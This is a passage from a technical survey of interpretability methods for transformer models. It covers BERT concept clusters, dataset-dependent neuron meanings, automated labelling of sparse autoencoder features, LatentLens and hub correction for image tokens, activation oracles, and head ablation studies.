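Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters at the last layer with conventional categories, counting a cluster as aligned with a label if at least 90% of its tokens had that label. By this standard, 30% of the clusters aligned with a part of speech and 23% with a pattern of capital letters. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the first figure to 50%. The threshold mostly solves the base-rate problem, since a random group of about 210 tokens, the average cluster size, would almost never reach 90% for a label that covers a fifth of the corpus. But a cluster of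 German towns also aligns with "proper noun" and with initial capitals, so alignment doesn't identify the property that defines a cluster. And the part-of-speech labels came from a classifier built on BERT, which may share some of the regularities in the clusters.

Annotating more layers by hand was impractical, so the researchers used these conventional labels for the other layers. Clusters based on shared letter sequences were most common before the first layer and became rarer with depth. Alignment with parts of speech was low in the early layers and high in the middle and upper ones. This roughly matches the "escape" example, though here all the words were visible. Clusters of the first words of sentences appeared almost only in the last layers, even though BERT receives each token's position in its input.

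Dalvi and colleagues also used the annotated clusters to build a larger dataset, the BERT ConceptNet. They first tried assigning each new word to the cluster with the nearest centre, but the clusters are too irregular in shape for this to work well, so they trained a classifier on the annotated clusters. On tokens it had not been trained on, 75% of its assignments were correct. They then applied it to 2 million more sentences and kept only assignments with a confidence above 0.97, which improves precision but leaves out many tokens. The resulting dataset has 997,195 labelled instances of the 174 concepts.

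Researchers can use these labels to look for finer distinctions inside the model. In a first trial, Dalvi and colleagues found that 19 entries of BERT's vectors were enough to recognise Muslim names, compared with 74 for persons in general, although the two counts came from different datasets. The labels depend on the original clustering, which assigns each token to exactly one cluster per layer. Two words that are alike in grammar but not in topic may therefore fall in different clusters, while exBERT can still list them as neighbours.

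## How the choice of dataset changes the apparent meaning of a neuron

exBERT's main example relied on a single novel, and Dalvi and colleagues took their clusters from news articles. Neither study tested whether other text would have led to the same interpretation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran such a test on single neurons and found that their apparent meaning often changed with the dataset.

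A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in a contextual embedding, and its activation is the value of that number for a given input. The usual way to interpret a neuron is to run a large dataset through the model, list the texts with the highest activation, called top-activating examples, and look for what they have in common. Researchers now use language models for much of this work and have labelled millions of units in newer models, so the effect of dataset choice matters well beyond BERT.

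### Three meanings for neuron 221

Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed to respond to something different in each of three datasets.

| Dataset | One of the top-activating sentences | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" | questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | a sentence that begins "On 15 September 1940" and describes an air battle | historical events, or sentences that open with a date |
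| Novels | "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat" | someone taking out an object |

Bolukbasi and colleagues do not name the third pattern, but in all three of their examples from novels, someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. They used the same model each time and changed only the text.

To find out how common this is, they collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the three above and a random sample of Wikipedia. They ran uncased BERT-base on each sentence and kept the last-layer vector of the special token at its start, a common way to represent a whole sentence. The activation of a sentence with vector x along a direction v is the dot product v·x. For a neuron, v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. They also used random directions, which mix all 768 neurons.

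Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
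| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The 80% figure doesn't measure how many neurons kept their meaning across corpora, because each set came from a single corpus.

The result for random directions is the most damaging to the case for interpreting single neurons. If training had turned neurons into detectors for particular concepts, their top-activating examples should have shown patterns more often than those of an arbitrary direction. They did not, so a researcher who finds a clear pattern for a neuron would probably have found one for almost any direction. A pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself is a meaningful unit. A comparison with random sentences alone would have hidden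 this problem, because the neurons' top sentences show patterns much more often than random sentences do. Neurons may still carry information about concepts, and with so few sets the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

### Where the patterns come from

A neuron can appear to have two meanings because its activation is only one number in a vector. In the following invented example, each embedding has two numbers, and the neuron is the first.

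| Sentence | Corpus | Embedding | Activation | Cosine with the song question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a song | questions | (2, 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Question about cooking | questions | (1, 6) | 1 | 0.99 |
| Sentence opening with a date | encyclopedia | (2, −6) | 2 | −0.80 |
| Description of a village | encyclopedia | (1, −6) | 1 | −0.88 |

The song question ranks first in one corpus, and the dated sentence ranks first in the other. Both have an activation of 2, although their vectors point in very different directions.

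BERT's embeddings of the four real corpora also occupy different regions, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its embedding with high accuracy. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between every pair of corpora. The two ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, where neither corpus is clearly a better guide to what the neuron responds to. In the other 62%, every top activation in one corpus was higher than every one in the other. Merging two such corpora would not reveal both patterns, because all ten top activations would come from the same corpus.

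Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns among a direction's top sentences, those farthest along it, mainly to local coherence, meaning that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top sentences often come from one cluster. To test this, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped more than twice as much for directions with a recognisable pattern (a score of 0.026) as for those without one (0.010).

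Unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora data, the 1% of questions that were most distant from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One of them, about the meaning of a word in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 neurons, so its presence there reveals little about any one neuron. But leaving out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not remove the illusion.

The annotators are a third source of error. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Even among the random sets, slightly more than half contained a pattern according to at least one annotator.

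### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, sentences about mathematics become more frequent along some direction, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it is meaningful only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. If the concept is local, sentences about mathematics lie close together but do not become steadily more frequent along any direction.

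They looked for the first two kinds by sorting each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23–30% of pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora at once. If trends in different corpora were unrelated, about 0.5% of pairs would show trends in all four, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. But most trends in one corpus do not hold in all four.

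The global trends are also hard to spot by reading examples. The quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are" followed these trends for the most neurons, but few annotators would identify them as what ten sentences have in common. A neuron may also combine several global concepts. If it combined ten, each of its top ten sentences might show a different one, and the set would look meaningless.

### What carries over to nearest-neighbour matching

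exBERT looks for the stored vectors most similar to a query, while Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences along a direction. Nearest-neighbour matching therefore avoids part of the problem. In the invented example, the song question and the dated sentence have the same activation, but a cosine of −0.80 sets them far apart. Local coherence, which misleads someone who is interpreting a neuron, is exactly what a search for similar vectors measures.

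Search results depend just as much on the corpus, because a search can return only contexts that the corpus contains, and a larger corpus may contain closer matches. People can also see accidental patterns in the matched sentences, although counting labels and comparing the counts with a base rate reduces this risk. The same illusion arises when researchers draw general conclusions about a head from one search, as Hoover and colleagues did with head 2-0 and possessives.

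It is unclear how often the choice of dataset changes a neuron's apparent meaning in exBERT, because exBERT uses vectors for single words and Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors for whole sentences. They also focused on the last layer, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same effect.

### Labels written by language models

Reading examples by hand is too slow for models with thousands of neurons per layer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, trace the automated method to Steven Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe neurons of GPT-2. Because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a few directions chosen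 from a large set. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the model's vector, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h contains the activation of every feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second term, a constant λ times the sum of the activations, keeps most features at zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.

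Paulo and colleagues ran models on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 short passages with the active tokens marked to the language model Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a description. They then scored each description on other passages. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.

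The choice of examples affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on top-activating examples were specific but did not cover the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on examples from across the whole activation range were sometimes too broad.

A label that is too broad can still score well, depending on the passages used to test it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public directory of labelled features, connects with web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, because it responds specifically to the programming language Dart. Suppose a detection test used 50 passages of Dart code and 50 random passages, one of them about other programming. A scorer that applied the label "programming" perfectly would classify 99 of the 100 passages correctly. If all 50 non-Dart passages were about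 other programming, it would classify only 50 correctly.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels with harder comparisons, including passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being labelled. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and two language models that test each other's descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) produces labels without example texts. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. This removes the choice of examples from the labelling step, but the label may still fail to predict which new texts activate the feature.

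In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) applied automated labelling to attention heads. They first looked for neurons in GPT-2 that help predict a particular word, such as "as". GPT-4 then described how the passages in which a head helped activate such a neuron differed from those in which it did not. One head did so in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as". In GPT-2 Large, the descriptions scored an average of 0.575 on new passages, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Some worked well, but most were of limited use.

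Neo and colleagues argue that their method may avoid the illusion, partly because they used the Pile, a mixture of many datasets. Every set of passages they checked came from at least two of those datasets. That makes a shared pattern more convincing, but the highest activations may still come from only some kinds of text. The test passages also came from the Pile, so the scores do not measure how well the labels would perform on a new dataset.

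### Good scores from random networks

Random directions were the most revealing control for BERT, and models with random weights provide a similar control for automated labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. The label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the trained version scored higher in small models. When the researchers gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

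Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. A label like "the word 'return'" can correctly describe one of these features, because even a random network gives different words different vectors. A high score is therefore evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the model learned the concept in training.

*SAEBench* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, features from the trained version had only slightly higher label scores than features from a random version. But the trained version's features did much better on most tests that used known concepts, including one that tried to detect a concept from a few features. Label scores therefore do not measure most of what makes the trained features more useful.

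### Whether labels survive a change of data

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable label scores are when researchers change one part of the procedure. Their corpora were the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code. They calculated the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

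which is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores of one feature vary as much as those of different features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. The two numbers in each cell are for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random sample of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
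| Language model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

In Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 no more than expected by chance.

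The scores changed about as much between samples from one corpus as between corpora, so much of the instability is probably noise rather than a change in what the features respond to. The labels remained similar by two automatic measures, even where the scores varied. These results are therefore weaker evidence of an illusion than the three meanings of neuron 221, but they show that a high score from a single sample is a poor reason to select a feature.

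In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features respond to new texts that resemble their activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature, without a label, and had it write ten similar texts. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were good imitations, people who did not know the source of each text compared some of them with the originals. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. About 6% of well-labelled features therefore miss many of the texts that their labels seem to cover. The true share may be higher, because the study excluded rare features and those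 that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

Labels can also fail when the language or script changes. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. Karne selected Gemma-3-27B features that had Neuronpedia labels describing content and that responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence.

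| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" did not respond to the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired skier. The gap between Serbian and the other languages is partly a result of selecting only features that responded to the sentence in English and Russian. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so differences in word order may have caused some misses. Neither explanation accounts for the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because both versions of a sentence have the same words in the same order. Karne suggests that the features work less well in Cyrillic because the training data contained less Serbian text in that script. But a related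 feature may have responded instead, so a miss does not mean that the model failed to represent the content.

More abstract labels have done worse when tested. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active in written reasoning than in ordinary text. Inserting a few of the tokens each feature responds to most strongly into text without reasoning made 45–90% of the features more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A language model then looked for counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, and none passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" and stopped responding when a paraphrase kept the reasoning but dropped the phrase. The test was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds per feature and a feature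 that mixes reasoning with style would also fail. The study does not rule out that the models represent reasoning across many features.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found something close to a dataset-level concept. They searched Gemma 2 for features that indicate whether a question is answerable, using a dataset of questions about short passages. The best features were about 80% accurate on that dataset. Several also worked well on equations with or without unknown variables but did badly on yes/no questions. In an earlier layer, other features worked for yes/no questions, equations and questions about celebrities, but the search on the original dataset had not selected them. Linear probes trained on the full vectors were about 90% accurate on the original dataset and also transferred unevenly, so the problem is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

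## LatentLens: describing image tokens by their nearest words in context

The vectors in the previous sections all belong to words, but many language models now also process images, whose vectors have no words attached. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) interprets these vectors by finding their nearest neighbours among contextual embeddings of text. exBERT works similarly, but it counts the grammatical labels of the matches, while LatentLens returns the matching words and phrases. Krojer and colleagues found a recognisable meaning for about two thirds of image tokens, far more than with two older methods. In November 2026 they added a correction because a weakness of cosine similarity had distorted the results for three models.

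### From an image patch to a phrase

A vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder divides an image into small patches and produces a vector for each. The connector, often a small network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model processes these new vectors as image tokens, alongside the text tokens. For nine of their models, Krojer and colleagues trained only the connector, using captioned images. The resulting models could describe images although their language models had been trained only on text. This may be because the connector produces vectors similar to those of words.

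Krojer and colleagues describe LatentLens and the two older methods, EmbeddingLens and LogitLens, as versions of one procedure. It starts from the vector h of an image token at some layer and a set of candidate descriptions dⱼ, each with a stored vector rⱼ:

1. Compute a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every candidate.
2. Select the k candidates with the highest scores (here k = 5).
3. Return their descriptions.

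| Method | Stored vectors | Similarity f | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | the vectors that tokens have before the first layer | cosine | single tokens |
| LogitLens | the rows of the matrix that scores possible next tokens | dot product | single tokens |
| LatentLens | contextual embeddings from eight layers | cosine | words within phrases |

The two older methods can return only entries from the model's vocabulary, many of which are word fragments. They also use the same stored vectors at every layer, even though a token's vector changes between layers. Another problem with LogitLens is that its matrix is meant for predicting the next token. For an image of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but LogitLens returned continuations such as "es" and "potato".

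LatentLens builds its index by running 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images, through the language model. It stores vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 randomly chosen contexts per vocabulary token and layer. The descriptions contain 26,862 different tokens, so each layer contributes at most about 537,000 vectors. An index is about 26 gigabytes, and each language model needs its own.

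LatentLens compares an image token from any layer with the vectors stored from all eight layers. For a patch showing a church tower, one match was the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". Because the language models are autoregressive, only the words before "clocks" affect its stored vector. The researchers examined 50 matches already known to be interpretable and found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% and made it misleading in 8%.

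The closest phrase in the index is often not the closest one possible. For 20 image tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the best phrases and kept the versions with the highest cosine. This produced a closer phrase for 17 of them. For example, the cosine rose from 0.415 for "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" to 0.463 for "grand arched beige building".

### How many image tokens are interpretable?

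Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the descriptions. For each token, they gave it the image, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five best words from one method. They left out LatentLens's phrases, partly to keep the comparison fair. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 decided that at least one of the five words named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the image.

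To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 instances themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human labels in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The two reported figures imply that c was about 0.51, so the judge did clearly better than chance but still made a fair number of errors.

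Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. Nine of the models combined one of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B or Llama 3 8B) with one of three vision encoders. In these, LatentLens usually scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. EmbeddingLens scored 34–62% in the OLMo models but less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. LogitLens stayed below 25% in the early layers of all nine, then rose to 60–80% in the late layers of the OLMo models. A researcher who used only LogitLens would have concluded that most image tokens in early layers have no recognisable meaning.

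The scores are high even when the encoder has not learned from text. DINOv2, one of the three encoders, was trained only on images, and its tokens were about as interpretable as those from the other two. A linear connector also gave nearly the same score as the usual three-layer network.

One of the paper's control experiments suggests that the criterion is lenient. The researchers trained a connector to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, instead of training it on captions. The share of interpretable tokens fell from 72.3% to about 38%, and none of the nearest neighbours matched those of the original model. The tokens that still passed mostly had the same few general words as neighbours, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which would suit many images. Unrelated words rarely pass, however, since a connector at the start of training scored only about 12%.

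LatentLens's candidate words may also explain part of its advantage. Its index contains only words that people have used to describe images, while a model's vocabulary also includes pieces of computer code and words from many languages. Limiting EmbeddingLens to the 26,862 tokens in the index would show how much of the gap comes from the candidates and how much from using context.

Retraining a connector with a different seed changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.4 percentage points, but on average only 2.5 of a patch's five nearest tokens stayed the same. Krojer and colleagues report that the new nearest tokens still expressed very similar concepts.

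The size of the index matters less than one might expect. The researchers tested random subsets of the stored vectors with three models.

| Share of the index used | Interpretable tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

With 1% of the vectors, the index shrinks to about 250 megabytes. A smaller index still contains a fitting word for most patches, but the phrases are less precise. These subsets all come from the same kind of text, so the test can't show whether a different corpus would change the interpretation, as it did for neurons in BERT. Krojer and colleagues expect poorer descriptions for images that Visual Genome covers badly, such as specialised scientific ones.

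### Early image tokens match middle-layer text

The LatentLens index covers several layers, so it can also show which layer's text vectors an image token resembles most. Image tokens that had just entered the language model were usually closest to text from its middle layers, rather than from its first layers as one might expect. In the model that combines OLMo-7B with the SigLIP encoder, most neighbours of the incoming image tokens came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap. They found it in the nine models they had trained and in six existing ones.

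They interpret it as a sign that image tokens enter the language model in a form that text reaches only after several layers. Unlike a word's input vector, an image token has already been processed by the vision encoder. In line with this, image tokens changed little inside the language model. Their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, whereas for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

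The same result could partly reflect a bias in the search. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the nearest text always came from layer 16, whatever layer the image token came from. That could happen if vectors from layer 16 had high cosine similarity to image tokens in general. The November correction addresses this kind of bias, but the published update reports corrected scores only for interpretability, and only for three other models.

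### Hubs and how cosine similarity misleads

The share of image tokens that were interpretable varied much more among the six existing models than among the nine trained for the study. With LatentLens, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 55–62%, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored only 33–35%. Krojer and colleagues did not at first explain the variation. In November 2026 they traced the drops at certain layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B to hubs, a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbour of most image tokens whatever the image showed. After they standardised the vectors, roughly 50–80% of tokens were interpretable at every layer of these three models. The overall average of 68% appears to predate this correction, because it fits the old scores.

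Hubs are a common problem in searches over long vectors. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, explain that in a space with very many dimensions, most points can be almost equally far from one another. A point slightly nearer the centre then becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them. They found misleading hubs in comparisons of vectors within five language models, including OLMo-7B and Llama 3 8B, and advise correcting for hubs in all such comparisons. Image encoders have hubs too. *GICDM*, a 2026 paper on evaluating image generators, found the mildest effect in DINOv2 vectors of photographs, but even there 10% of the images were never among the five nearest neighbours of any other.

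Nielsen and colleagues also found hubs when models predict the next token by comparing their final vector with the vocabulary, the same comparison used in LogitLens. These hubs are frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma. They are useful for prediction because frequent tokens are often correct, but they would be poor descriptions of an image patch.

A two-dimensional example shows how a hub can arise and how standardising removes it. Suppose only the second entry of each vector represents content, and it is positive for dogs and negative for towers. A dog patch has the vector (22, 2), and a tower patch has (18, −2). The index contains "dog", "tower" and a blank space.

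| Stored text | Vector | Cosine with dog patch | Cosine with tower patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (10, 4) | 0.958 | 0.882 |
| "tower" | (10, −4) | 0.891 | 0.964 |
| blank | (12, 0) | 0.996 | 0.994 |

The blank is the nearest neighbour of both patches, although it represents neither a dog nor a tower. All the cosines are above 0.88 because every vector points roughly along the first axis. This is a two-dimensional version of the narrow cone that BERT's embeddings occupy. The first entry also dominates the calculation, contributing 220 of the dot product of 228 between the dog patch and "dog".

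Standardising replaces each entry x with

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the same entry across many other vectors. Krojer and colleagues calculated them separately for image and text. Suppose the image vectors have means of (20, 0) and standard deviations of (2, 1), and the text vectors have means of (10, 0) and standard deviations of (2, 2). The dog patch becomes (1, 2) and the tower patch (−1, −2).

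| Stored text | Standardised vector | Cosine with dog patch | Cosine with tower patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (0, 2) | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| "tower" | (0, −2) | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| blank | (1, 0) | 0.45 | −0.45 |

Each patch now matches the right word. Subtracting the means alone would not have been enough here, because the dog patch would have had a cosine of 0.71 with both "dog" and the blank. Some researchers still use only this simpler step. In *From Associations to Activations*, for example, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean before comparing the vectors of 5,000 nouns in eight language models.

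In real models, a few entries can dominate to a similar degree. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into one contribution per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|) for dimension i, in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose vectors have 768 entries. In the later layers, one to five dimensions accounted for most of the cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one dimension changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. exBERT uses the ordinary cosine on BERT's embeddings, so its matches in late layers may depend heavily on very few dimensions.

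Timkey and van Schijndel then set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Two vectors can therefore have a high cosine because of dimensions that have little effect on the model's predictions. Standardising brought the similarities closer to people's judgements of which words are alike.

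It is unclear whether dominant dimensions caused the hubs in LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues looked for such dimensions in the longest image vector from each of their nine trained models, and found large values spread over all the entries. Standardising worked in the other three models, but it corrects both an offset from zero and unequal scales, so its success does not identify the cause.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) had noticed part of the problem earlier, in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. When they applied LatentLens to four models, a small fraction of the neighbours were blank tokens with high cosine similarity, mostly in the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B. They searched for 32 neighbours and kept the first five that weren't blank. This removes blank hubs but would leave any hub that is an ordinary word.

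### Do the descriptions predict behaviour?

Krojer and colleagues did not establish whether the meanings they found affect what a model writes. If LatentLens describes a patch as "clocks" and the model mentions a clock, the model might be using information in other tokens, or a part of the patch's vector that contributes little to the cosine similarity. The researchers tried setting some image tokens to zero to see whether captions depended more on interpretable tokens than on the others. Some models behaved strangely, and the researchers considered the results too preliminary to publish.

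The share of interpretable tokens poorly predicts how well a model describes images. Tokens in the DINOv2 models were about as interpretable as those in the models with other encoders, but the DINOv2 models' captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.6 to 7.1 for the others.

Feucht and colleagues came closer to a causal test with another method. They identified the 10% of attention heads that contributed most when a model read a word in an image. Replacing each head's output with its average made the models unable to read the words. The same heads work on patches without text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". The researchers then added up the matrices that these heads apply to a vector, applied the sum to image tokens and used LogitLens to turn the result into words, a method they call the verbalization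 lens.

With a similar GPT-5 judge, the verbalization lens did about as well as LatentLens in three models and 40.5 percentage points better in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. But Krojer and colleagues later found hubs in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and other models, so the gap may be much smaller with standardised vectors.

By reversing the matrix, Feucht and colleagues obtained a direction v for each word, which they used to edit every image token a:

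a′ = a − λ v₁ + αλ v₂, with λ = (a · v₁) / |v₁|²

The edit removes the old concept v₁ and adds the new one, v₂, in proportion to how strongly the old one was present, so tokens without the old concept hardly change. After the researchers replaced "ant" with "iPod", Qwen3-VL-2B described an iPod resting on a plant stem. In tests on 256 images, such edits changed the object in the captions while largely preserving the other details. They worked best when the new concept was made stronger than the old one had been (α > 1).

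These results show that the directions used by the verbalization lens can influence captions in two Qwen3-VL models, but the neighbours that LatentLens returns were not tested. Krojer and colleagues suggest testing these directly by moving an image token towards a different neighbour and checking whether the caption changes accordingly. They expect it often would.

### Training a model to describe the vectors

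LatentLens can return only phrases from its index. Another approach is to train a language model to describe vectors in free text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. These oracles can answer specific questions, which LatentLens cannot, but their answers can be hard to verify. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too general to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a failure in which further training leaves an oracle unable to report particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the concept is missing, as with a failed probe.

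Training an oracle requires examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the need for such examples by training two models together. One describes a vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Both first train on text summaries and then learn to reduce the reconstruction error. The method is similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a written description in place of the list of feature activations. The second model recovered 60–80% of the variance in the vectors from the descriptions.

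Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The descriptions sometimes contained invented details, such as a king's name when the text mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. LatentLens can also return an unsuitable phrase, but its phrases are real text, and anyone can recalculate the similarity that led to the match.

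Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its vector at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and changing related words, and rebuilt one vector from the original description and another from the edited one. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own vector at the line break. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

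## Testing whether a head carries out the role assigned to it

The rabbit experiment tested an interpretation by changing a vector and checking what the model wrote next. For attention heads, the simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove a head's output or its attention pattern and measure what the model does worse. The first such studies, from 2019, found that trained models could lose many heads with little loss in performance, including some whose attention patterns looked meaningful. Work from 2026 adds a stricter test, in which researchers move a head's output into another prompt. If the head carries an instruction such as "add", the instruction should move with it.

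### Removing heads from trained models

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with zeros. Their English–French translation model had 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that processes the source sentence. They measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and four of those eight improved it. A BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also kept most of its accuracy when it lost any single head.

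A head may contribute to a task even when removing it has little effect, because other heads may do the same work. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives an example from a small model trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing any one of four heads lowered its accuracy from 84% to between 60% and 83%. These four losses add up to 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together lowered accuracy by 69 points. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

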